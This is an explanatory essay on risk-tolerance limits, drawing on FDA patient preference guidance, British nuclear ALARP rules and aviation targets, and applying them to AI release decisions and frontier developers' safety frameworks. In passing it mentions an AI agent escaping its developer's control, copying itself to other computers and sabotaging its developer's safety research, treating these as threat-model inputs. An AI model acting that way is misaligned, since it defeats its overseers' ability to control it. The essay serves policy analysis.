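On 30 March 2026 the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance on patient preference studies with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026). Companies may submit evidence of patients' preferences at any stage, from trial planning to enforcement disputes, but they don't have to, and the guidance does not bind the agency. In 2016 the FDA had already asked for a representative sample, participants who understand the questions, and an analysis that reflects differences between patients.

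The new version has more detail on method, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*. The FDA wants companies to design each study around a specific regulatory decision and to agree the list of attributes with the agency early. It may give little weight to a study that leaves out an important benefit or risk, and it generally rejects estimates beyond the levels that participants saw. By that standard, the arthritis choice experiment's limit for mild side effects would not count.

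The guidance also tells companies to leave out attributes that play no part in the FDA's decision, such as cost. Yet cost was one of the two things that mattered most to patients choosing weight-loss surgery, according to Michigan Medicine's *Cost and Weight-Loss Potential Matter Most to Bariatric Surgery Patients*. A study that follows the guidance therefore measures the trade-off the FDA judges, which is narrower than the choice patients face.

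Hogan Lovells describes two cases in which preference studies had a practical effect. In one, a manufacturer used the threshold technique with 142 patients to show that they would accept the added risk of home dialysis without a caregiver present, and the FDA cleared the machine for that use. In the other, a study of parents' preferences determined how a trial would measure the success of a new ear tube for children. The firm still considers the FDA's record of relying on such evidence limited.

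*Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* reports interviews showing that European regulators seldom receive preference studies and don't consider them systematically. That may change for drugs. Medmarc's *FDA Updates Patient Preference Guidance* reports that an international body that harmonises drug regulation published draft guidance on preference studies in November 2025, and that the FDA invited comments on adopting it.

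### Limits for nuclear plants and aircraft

Britain's limits on industrial risk grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, wrote in 1986 that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk" and asked the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. The document says that final judgements about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone" but also for the people who bear the risk.

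In practice, officials wrote the document with expert advice and then invited comments. By July 1988, 24 organisations and individuals had responded, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. Open invitations like this often reach few people. When the FDA asked for comments on its plan for the obesity survey, it received none. The survey reached 540 people because the researchers approached them directly.

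The Health and Safety Executive based its limits on risks that people already lived with. It found that hardly any workers faced more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of death a year, apart from small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots. It made that the limit for workers. It reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower and set it at 1 in 10,000, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It considered a risk of 1 in a million "broadly acceptable", because people don't change their behaviour to avoid risks of that size, such as being electrocuted at home.

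This is Starr's approach, and it has the same weakness, because a miner may have had no better job available. The factor of ten is also a judgement. With Starr's factor of 1,000 for imposed risks, the highest risk regulators could allow would have been 1 in a million, which is instead the level at which they can stop asking for improvements.

| Risk | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, Britain | 1 in 1,000 a year | Risks in the most dangerous ordinary jobs |
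| Death of a member of the public from any large plant, Britain | 1 in 10,000 a year | A tenth of the limit for workers |
| The same for a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 a year | A later inquiry, at Hinkley Point |
| Prompt death of a neighbour in a reactor accident, US | About 1 in 2 million a year | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Past accident rates |

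Britain's nuclear accident targets are not legal limits. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now oversees the industry, compares them to reference levels derived from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986 after workshops and public comment. Under these goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that a neighbour already faced, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer. Americans had about a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million for accidents, and it was about 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The commissioners chose 0.1% to keep the added risk insignificant, and did not derive it from what the neighbours said they would accept.

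Engineers derived aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. They attributed a tenth of these accidents to failures in the aircraft's systems, which gave one in 10 million. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic faults and divided the risk equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each fault separately, and quoting it as the total risk of an hour's flight makes flying look far safer than it is.

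### As low as reasonably practicable

When a plant's risk is between the British limit of 1 in 10,000 and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must still make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must pay for every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive expects proportionately more spending near the limit than near the broadly acceptable level. It also distinguishes a tolerable risk, which people live with for the sake of a benefit and expect the operator to keep reducing, from an acceptable risk, which they are content to leave as it is.

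Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1-in-20,000 chance a year of being killed by an accident there. A new valve would halve the risk and so prevent one expected death over 40 years. If the regulator values a prevented death at £2 million and treats costs as grossly disproportionate above ten times that value, the operator must install the valve unless it costs more than £20 million. If the risk were 2 in a million, halving it would prevent 0.04 expected deaths. With no extra multiple at that low level, the operator would have to spend at most £80,000. (The multiples are invented.)

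Public preferences enter nuclear regulation through the monetary value placed on preventing a death. British government departments have long based this value on surveys that asked people what they would pay for safer roads, not safer nuclear power.

If an AI company treated its risk threshold like the upper limit in ALARP, it could not stop at a 0.9% chance of a serious incident just because its threshold was 1%. It would have to show that further safeguards would cost far too much for the risk they would remove, which would still require estimating how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

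### Individual and societal risk

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a year. In a town of 10,000 people, it could mean that one person dies every year, or that an accident kills everyone once in 10,000 years. Most people would consider these very different. Regulators therefore also look at societal risk, which covers the total harm from a large accident, including abandoned land, lost production and political disruption.

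The Health and Safety Executive wanted to multiply each of these losses by its probability and add up the results, but saw no reliable way to price them, so it looked at other disasters that Britain had spent money to prevent. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. Safety improvements at the industrial sites on Canvey Island had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. The regulator concluded from these cases that society will tolerate at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a major disaster when it has little choice, and that people might reasonably demand less risk from nuclear power, which they can do without.

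The number of reactors made this harder to apply. In 1988 the regulator suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. In 1992 it decided to limit the risk from each plant instead, because nobody knew how many plants companies would build or how safe the designs would be. But twenty plants that each meet the limit can together create nearly twenty times the risk of one. Risk can add up in the same way when several AI developers each release an agent within their own limit.

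### Which conditions hold for AI

The obesity survey was useful to the FDA partly because the same patient gets the weight loss and the risk of dying from the implant. She can compare the two herself, so nobody has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. She also has to consent to the implant. Patients who find the risk too high can decline, so the FDA didn't need the average patient to accept it. Regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* said they would be willing to approve a product if one subgroup of patients would tolerate its risks. Finally, a trial had measured how much weight patients lost and how often complications occurred, so the agency could compare the device's results with what patients said they wanted.

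Most of this also applies to medical AI devices, such as software that reads breast scans. If a trial showed that ten healthy women have an unnecessary biopsy for every extra cancer the software finds early, researchers could ask women how many such biopsies they would accept. The women who answered would be the kind of people who stand to gain or lose. The trial's results may stop applying if the company updates the software or a hospital uses a different scanner, but the hospital can keep counting the cancers found and the unnecessary biopsies. Consent is weaker than for an implant, because the hospital chooses the software and patients may not know about it. The hospital could fix this by telling patients and offering to have a radiologist read the scan instead.

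For a general-purpose model, the answer depends on the harm. If an agent deletes its user's files or books the wrong flight, the person harmed is also the one who benefits from using it. She can stop using it, and the company can measure how often such mistakes happen across thousands of tasks. A survey much like the FDA's could measure what error rate users would accept to save an hour of work.

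These conditions fail for a serious incident. If the agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the patients bear most of the harm, while the agent's customers get most of the benefit of using it. Clara cannot decline the risk if Anna accepts it, whereas two obese patients could each choose for themselves. A trial also cannot establish the probability of such an incident, because attackers change their methods and customers find uses that nobody tested.

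In 1992 the Health and Safety Executive judged that, even for ordinary software, engineers could not justify claiming a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 per demand for a safety-critical program. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 demands that are representative of real use, without a failure. Demonstrating aviation's rate of one in a billion per hour the same way would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

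Nuclear engineers get around this by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and by backing up the software with a simple hardwired system that can shut the reactor down. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and it is hard to see what simple system could stop an agent that has already copied itself to someone else's computers.

A serious AI incident is more like a reactor accident than a failed implant, in that the people exposed cannot choose for themselves whether to accept the risk. The Health and Safety Executive thought that, for this reason, society could settle such questions only through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts. A legislature could learn from a survey of hospital patients what chance of an outage they would accept. But it would still have to decide on behalf of those who refuse, and it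 would need an estimate of the risk, which no trial can provide.

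## How stakeholder limits enter AI release decisions

Suppose a company or regulator has consulted stakeholders and set a limit of a 1% chance that the AI agent causes a serious incident within twelve months. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to apply such a limit to a particular model. The company can apply it directly by estimating the risk of the release and comparing it with the limit, as most hazardous industries do. It can also apply it indirectly by working out in advance which capability would push the risk over the limit, then testing the model for that capability. Both methods need a risk model, which traces the steps from the agent to the harm.

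### Comparing an estimate with the limit

Take an invented risk model that covers only deliberate misuse. In a year, attackers make 100 serious attempts to turn the agent against organisations that provide essential services. The safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. When an attempt gets past them, the agent breaks in 3% of the time, and one break-in in 100 knocks out a service for a week. The chance of a serious incident is then about

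100 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

The estimated risk is below the limit, so the company can release the agent. But all four numbers behind the estimate are partly guesswork, and their errors multiply. If attackers actually make 200 attempts, the safeguards let through one in five, and the agent breaks in 7.5% of the time, the risk is 3%, which is ten times the estimate and three times the limit. None of these errors is large, but together they lead the company to release an agent that exceeds the limit.

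The company can allow for such errors by approving only releases whose estimated risk is well below the limit. With a 1% limit and a fivefold safety margin, the estimate must be below 0.2%.

| Estimated risk | Verdict at the 1% limit | Verdict with a margin of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (ten times lower) | Release | Release |
| 0.3% (best estimate) | Release | Do not release |
| 3% (ten times higher) | Do not release | Do not release |

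Even this margin doesn't cover a tenfold error, since an agent with an estimated risk of 0.19% would pass and could carry a true risk of 1.9%. A margin of ten would cover it, but the company would then hold back an agent with an estimated risk of 0.15%, even if the estimate was right and the risk was far below what people had said they would accept.

Part of the margin only corrects for uncertainty in the risk estimate. Suppose the assessors think there is a 50% chance that their estimate of 0.3% is right, a 25% chance that it is ten times too low and a 25% chance that it is ten times too high. The average of the three possibilities is 0.91%, because the risk would be 2.7 percentage points higher in the second case but only 0.27 points lower in the third. Someone who maximises expected utility would compare this average with her limit, so a margin of about three does no more than make this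 correction.

Any margin beyond that expresses a preference for wrongly blocking a safe release over wrongly approving a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues list this preference among the value judgements involved in setting a limit, and suggest a larger margin for more consequential and irreversible harms. The people who gave the limit could reasonably expect a say in the margin too. If an interviewer asks Emma about "a 3% chance" without telling her whether the figure is well supported or a guess, the company is left to choose the margin.

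If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Suppose better monitoring stops 99 attempts in 100 instead of 90. The estimate falls to 0.03%, and the agent passes with a margin of five. It would meet the 1% limit even if the true risk were ten times the new estimate. The figure of 99 is now the weakest part of the estimate, and a company that wants to release its agent has a strong incentive to believe it.

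While risk estimates are this unreliable, Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk threshold to decide a release by itself. A company that exceeds one might instead have to commission more thorough tests from outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release.

### Turning the limit into a capability threshold

The company can also use the risk model in reverse, keeping the other three numbers fixed to calculate what break-in success rate would bring the risk to the limit. With 100 attempts, one in ten getting through and one break-in in 100 causing a long outage, a success rate of 10% produces a 1% risk. With a margin of five, the highest acceptable success rate is 2%. The company can then make it a rule that an agent that breaks into more than 2% of realistic test networks does not go on general sale with the present safeguards, which would rule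 out the agent in the example, at 3%.

Testers can check such a rule before the release. If the agent fails 150 break-in attempts in a row, testers can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 2%, as long as the test networks resemble real ones and the agent is really trying to break in.

However, the threshold is reliable only if the numbers that the company kept fixed remain accurate. If the agent becomes popular and attackers make 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, an agent that just meets the 2% rule carries a 2% risk of a serious incident, twice the original limit, even though its test result hasn't changed. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the direct comparison as a backup in case a capability threshold is inaccurate or goes out of date.

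A 2024 paper found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. It warned that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict. A company that doesn't estimate the probability of harm also can't apply a limit that stakeholders set on that probability.

### What the companies' frameworks contain

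Most frontier developers have adopted capability thresholds without publishing an underlying risk limit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers have little historical data for estimating risks. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a model that crosses a capability threshold must pass a second test of whether it is safe enough to deploy with its safeguards in place. A limit on acceptable risk would belong in this second test, but in June 2025 the Forum's members stated their criteria in words, not numbers. OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and Amazon asked whether they "appropriately mitigate" them. Whether safeguards are sufficient depends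 on how much risk somebody is willing to accept, and these criteria don't specify that amount.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets no maximum probability of harm. One of its capability thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that cross it, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

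Outsiders can comment on these reports but not block a decision. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report both covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and has so many redactions that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, assess its reasoning and the level of risk, but the approval procedure has no step for finding out what risk the public would accept. Staff have a better way to give their views, because at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and the two decision-makers receive internal feedback on it.

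GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations unilaterally. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway, its board and the trust also have to approve the report. Anthropic can therefore apply a looser standard because of what competitors do, but approval is harder to get. Its decision in November to pause general releases shows that its executives will sometimes stop without a fixed limit, but people exposed to the risk can't count on them to do so.

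OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability. Instead, it describes tiers of capability, and OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached the next one. Academics, other experts and governments can contribute to the risk assessment, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations.

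OpenAI also says it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size. It treats the result of a single capability test as a minimum, since users may later get more out of a model, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. The margin made OpenAI quicker to declare that the model might be dangerous, but outsiders still don't know what remaining risk it accepted when it released the model.

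OpenAI's broader safety policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which in May OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the policy's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The policy also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must first confirm that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, must acknowledge the change publicly, and must remain more protective than the rival. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may change.

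The forum's report describes Google's and Meta's rules as of June 2025, and both companies may have revised them since. Google's adoption of its own protocols depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk according to whether they could enable specified catastrophes. It counted only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore lower the risk that Meta attributed to its own model.

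| Framework | Numerical limit on risk | Who decides | Role for outsiders | Can competitors' conduct loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Some outside reviews of the risk analysis | Yes, with approval from the board and trust |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Severity only | OpenAI, after advice from its safety group | Experts and governments inform the assessment | Yes, on the conditions in its 2025 policy |
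| Google, June 2025 | None reported | Google | Discussions with academia, government and industry | Yes |
| Meta, June 2025 | None reported | Meta | The same kind of discussions | Yes, through the "net new" test |

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires developers to apply criteria for accepting risk, include a safety margin and give their reasons for going ahead with a release. The margin must allow for changes in the model after testing, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that users might get around. None of these factors depends on what competitors do, so a competitor's conduct could loosen the standard only if the criteria for accepting risk took it into account.

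The Code doesn't prescribe a numerical limit. A company may express its risk estimate as a probability and an amount of damage, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary under the Code, shows how a company can claim to comply without publishing a probability. Developers must include a safety margin and give reasons, but they don't have to consult the people exposed to the risk. A regulator could still question their choices, such as why a company chose a margin of two and not ten. An April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often included no safety margin.

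Stakeholders who set a limit for "release" could also miss an important part of the risk, because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about decisions on internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, but the exposure will already have begun by then. A limit on releases alone would not have covered the research model behind much of the Hugging Face break-in.

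### When the baseline moves

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident from all AI agents is 1%, and every developer may add up to one percentage point. Ten developers release agents one after another, each adding half a point and measuring only its own contribution. All ten stay within the limit, but the total chance rises to 6%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". If the developers had all measured the total increase from the original 1%, the third release would have exceeded the limit.

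The forum also sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline. Such a baseline could hold back careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic similarly defends its new policy by arguing that if one company pauses while the rest go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research.

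This argument works best for misuse. If criminals can already hire a rival's agent to break into hospitals, withholding an equally capable one does little to protect the hospitals. The argument is much weaker for an agent that escapes its developer's control, because one company's escaped agent doesn't make another company's agent less likely to escape.

Measuring only the added risk also changes the question that stakeholders answered. If Clara said she would accept a 0.08% chance of a week without hospital records, she presumably meant the total chance from AI agents, not 0.08% from each developer. An interviewer should ask which she meant.

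Other industries also measure risk against a baseline. In European transport regulation, for example, a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues liken this to how AI developers measure added risk. But they warn that developers use different baselines, such as human performance, their own earlier models or rivals' models, and that the total risk may rise unnoticed as baselines shift.

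### Adding up different risks

A company can also meet its limit for every kind of harm and still create more total risk than anyone wanted. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly cover risks one at a time and often omit the rule for judging them together or leave it implicit. In its current policy, Anthropic promises an overall risk assessment but gives no formula for it.

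A simple rule would add up the share of each limit that a release uses and fail the release if the total exceeds 100%. Suppose the agent has a 0.6% chance of causing a serious break-in (limit 1%), a 1% chance of causing a large data leak (limit 2%), and a 0.1% chance of sabotaging its developer's safety research (limit 0.5%). The release uses 60%, 50% and 20% of the three limits, or 130% in total, so it fails even though it is within each limit. Occupational hygienists use a similar rule when workers breathe several chemicals with the same effect on the body. The rule makes sense here if people set all three limits in return for the same benefit.

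Regulators can also set a single limit for the combined risk from several hazards. Koessler and colleagues report that the US space industry used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about their sum. An operator can then accept more risk from one hazard if it reduces the risk from another. But all three launch hazards can injure or kill people nearby, whereas an AI model may also discriminate against job applicants or spread propaganda. There is no obvious way to weigh these harms against a hospital outage.

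Ziosi and colleagues also describe a principle under which a new risk is acceptable if the organisation has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. An AI company might argue that its agent adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a serious incident but removes 0.5 points by helping defenders find security holes. Total risk would fall, but if only wealthy hospitals buy the agent for defence, patients at a poor clinic would face a higher risk. The company would therefore have to show how the risk changes for each exposed group.

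It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release that looks good overall. If a rule only adds up risks and benefits, a large enough benefit or a low enough risk elsewhere could offset any danger. Separate limits on the most serious harms, along with a limit on the total, would prevent that, but someone would have to choose each limit.

### Whether exposed people should set the limit

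In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, called for a discussion with stakeholders "from across the AI lifecycle", a phrase that could leave out hospital patients. In June it wrote that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse, diverse stakeholder input, and appropriate governance structures". The forum did not say when the public discussion would take place or who would hold it, and its members continue to make these decisions in the meantime.

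Other industries offer little precedent for asking the public how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues identify three main ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk: looking at the dangers people already accept, copying another industry's level, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry's level. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

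Supporters of asking stakeholders point out that a few executives already decide how much risk is acceptable, on behalf of people who never agreed to it. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the statistics favour the operation, and these supporters see no reason why an AI company should have more freedom.

Opponents reply that societies constantly impose small risks on people without asking. Nobody could drive, for example, if every pedestrian endangered by cars had a veto. This is a good objection to requiring unanimous consent, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to companies. Legislatures set the speed limits and licensing rules that drivers follow, and pedestrians can vote those legislatures out. Frontier developers' frameworks are not subject to a comparable outside limit on catastrophic risk, so the people exposed to that risk have not had even this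 indirect form of consent.

Defenders of expert cost-benefit analysis worry that surveys and panels count only the people they reach. A frontier model can harm or benefit people anywhere in the world. A child who would survive because of an AI-designed drug has as much at stake as Clara, but nobody will invite the child to a panel. Experts can at least try to include everyone's gains and losses, and they are less likely to confuse a one-in-a-thousand risk with a one-in-a-million risk.

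In practice the experts' totals also vary widely with their assumptions. Economic models have put the highest acceptable risk of extinction from AI anywhere from well under 1% to above 90%. When shipping regulators worked out how much benefit justifies a given risk, they measured benefit by company revenue in aviation. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, particularly where harms are hard to quantify. The experts would also still need somebody to tell them how to value lives and delays.

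Unstable survey answers are a more serious problem for those who want exposed people to set the limit. If a change of wording can reverse a majority, whoever writes the question has much of the power that the public was supposed to have. Supporters can reply that unstable answers still rule out some releases. In the arthritis survey, the two methods gave limits that differed by less than a factor of three, while the estimate in the agent example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If people's limits lie between 0.5% and 1.5%, a release with a 10% risk is unacceptable whichever method the interviewer used. This reply is convincing for risks of a few per cent, but much weaker for a one-in-a-million catastrophe, where nobody has shown that answers reflect the size of the risk at all.

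Both sides can appeal to the interests of future generations. Opponents of surveys can argue that people alive today may delay medicines that would help their descendants, while supporters of caution can argue that extinction would prevent those descendants from existing. A survey doesn't settle this disagreement, and neither does an expert's formula, since Jones's model produced almost opposite results depending on whether AI lengthens life.

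One compromise is for regulators to set the limit, using people's stated preferences as evidence. Koessler and colleagues favour regulators because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders, and they suggest public consultation as one way to involve people. Suppose a regulator finds that most customers would accept a 2% chance of a serious incident, while most hospital patients would refuse anything above 0.2%. It might set a general limit of 1% and a separate limit of 0.2% for incidents that affect hospitals. Rules for US oil and gas facilities already set stricter risk thresholds for places with vulnerable people, such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The regulator could also fix the safety margin, so that companies can't use up the whole limit with optimistic estimates.

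Supporters of public control may object that a regulator can consult the patients and then ignore them. Requiring the regulator to publish the survey and justify any limit looser than the patients' would make that harder, and would give a court or parliament something to examine. Advocates of cost-benefit analysis may object that the patients' 0.2% limit does not reflect the cost of meeting it. The regulator could compare that cost with the harm avoided before setting the limit, and publish both.

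Applying a risk limit would be difficult in practice. A regulator would have to check the companies' risk estimates, and Koessler and colleagues expect that it may need to produce its own. That would require the government and the companies to share information that each would rather keep private. A strict limit in one country also does little to protect its hospitals if an AI agent sold in another country can reach them. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers and that countries harmonise their standards, which would help with both problems. But judging whether a safety argument is strong enough does not settle how much risk people should bear, so the third parties would still need to be given a limit.

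Even a well-chosen limit will leave some patients exposed to more risk than they accept. A regulator can't give each of them a veto, but it could require the company to pay for backup systems at their hospitals before the release and to compensate these patients automatically after an outage. They would then have some protection, and the company would bear more of the cost of the risk it imposes.
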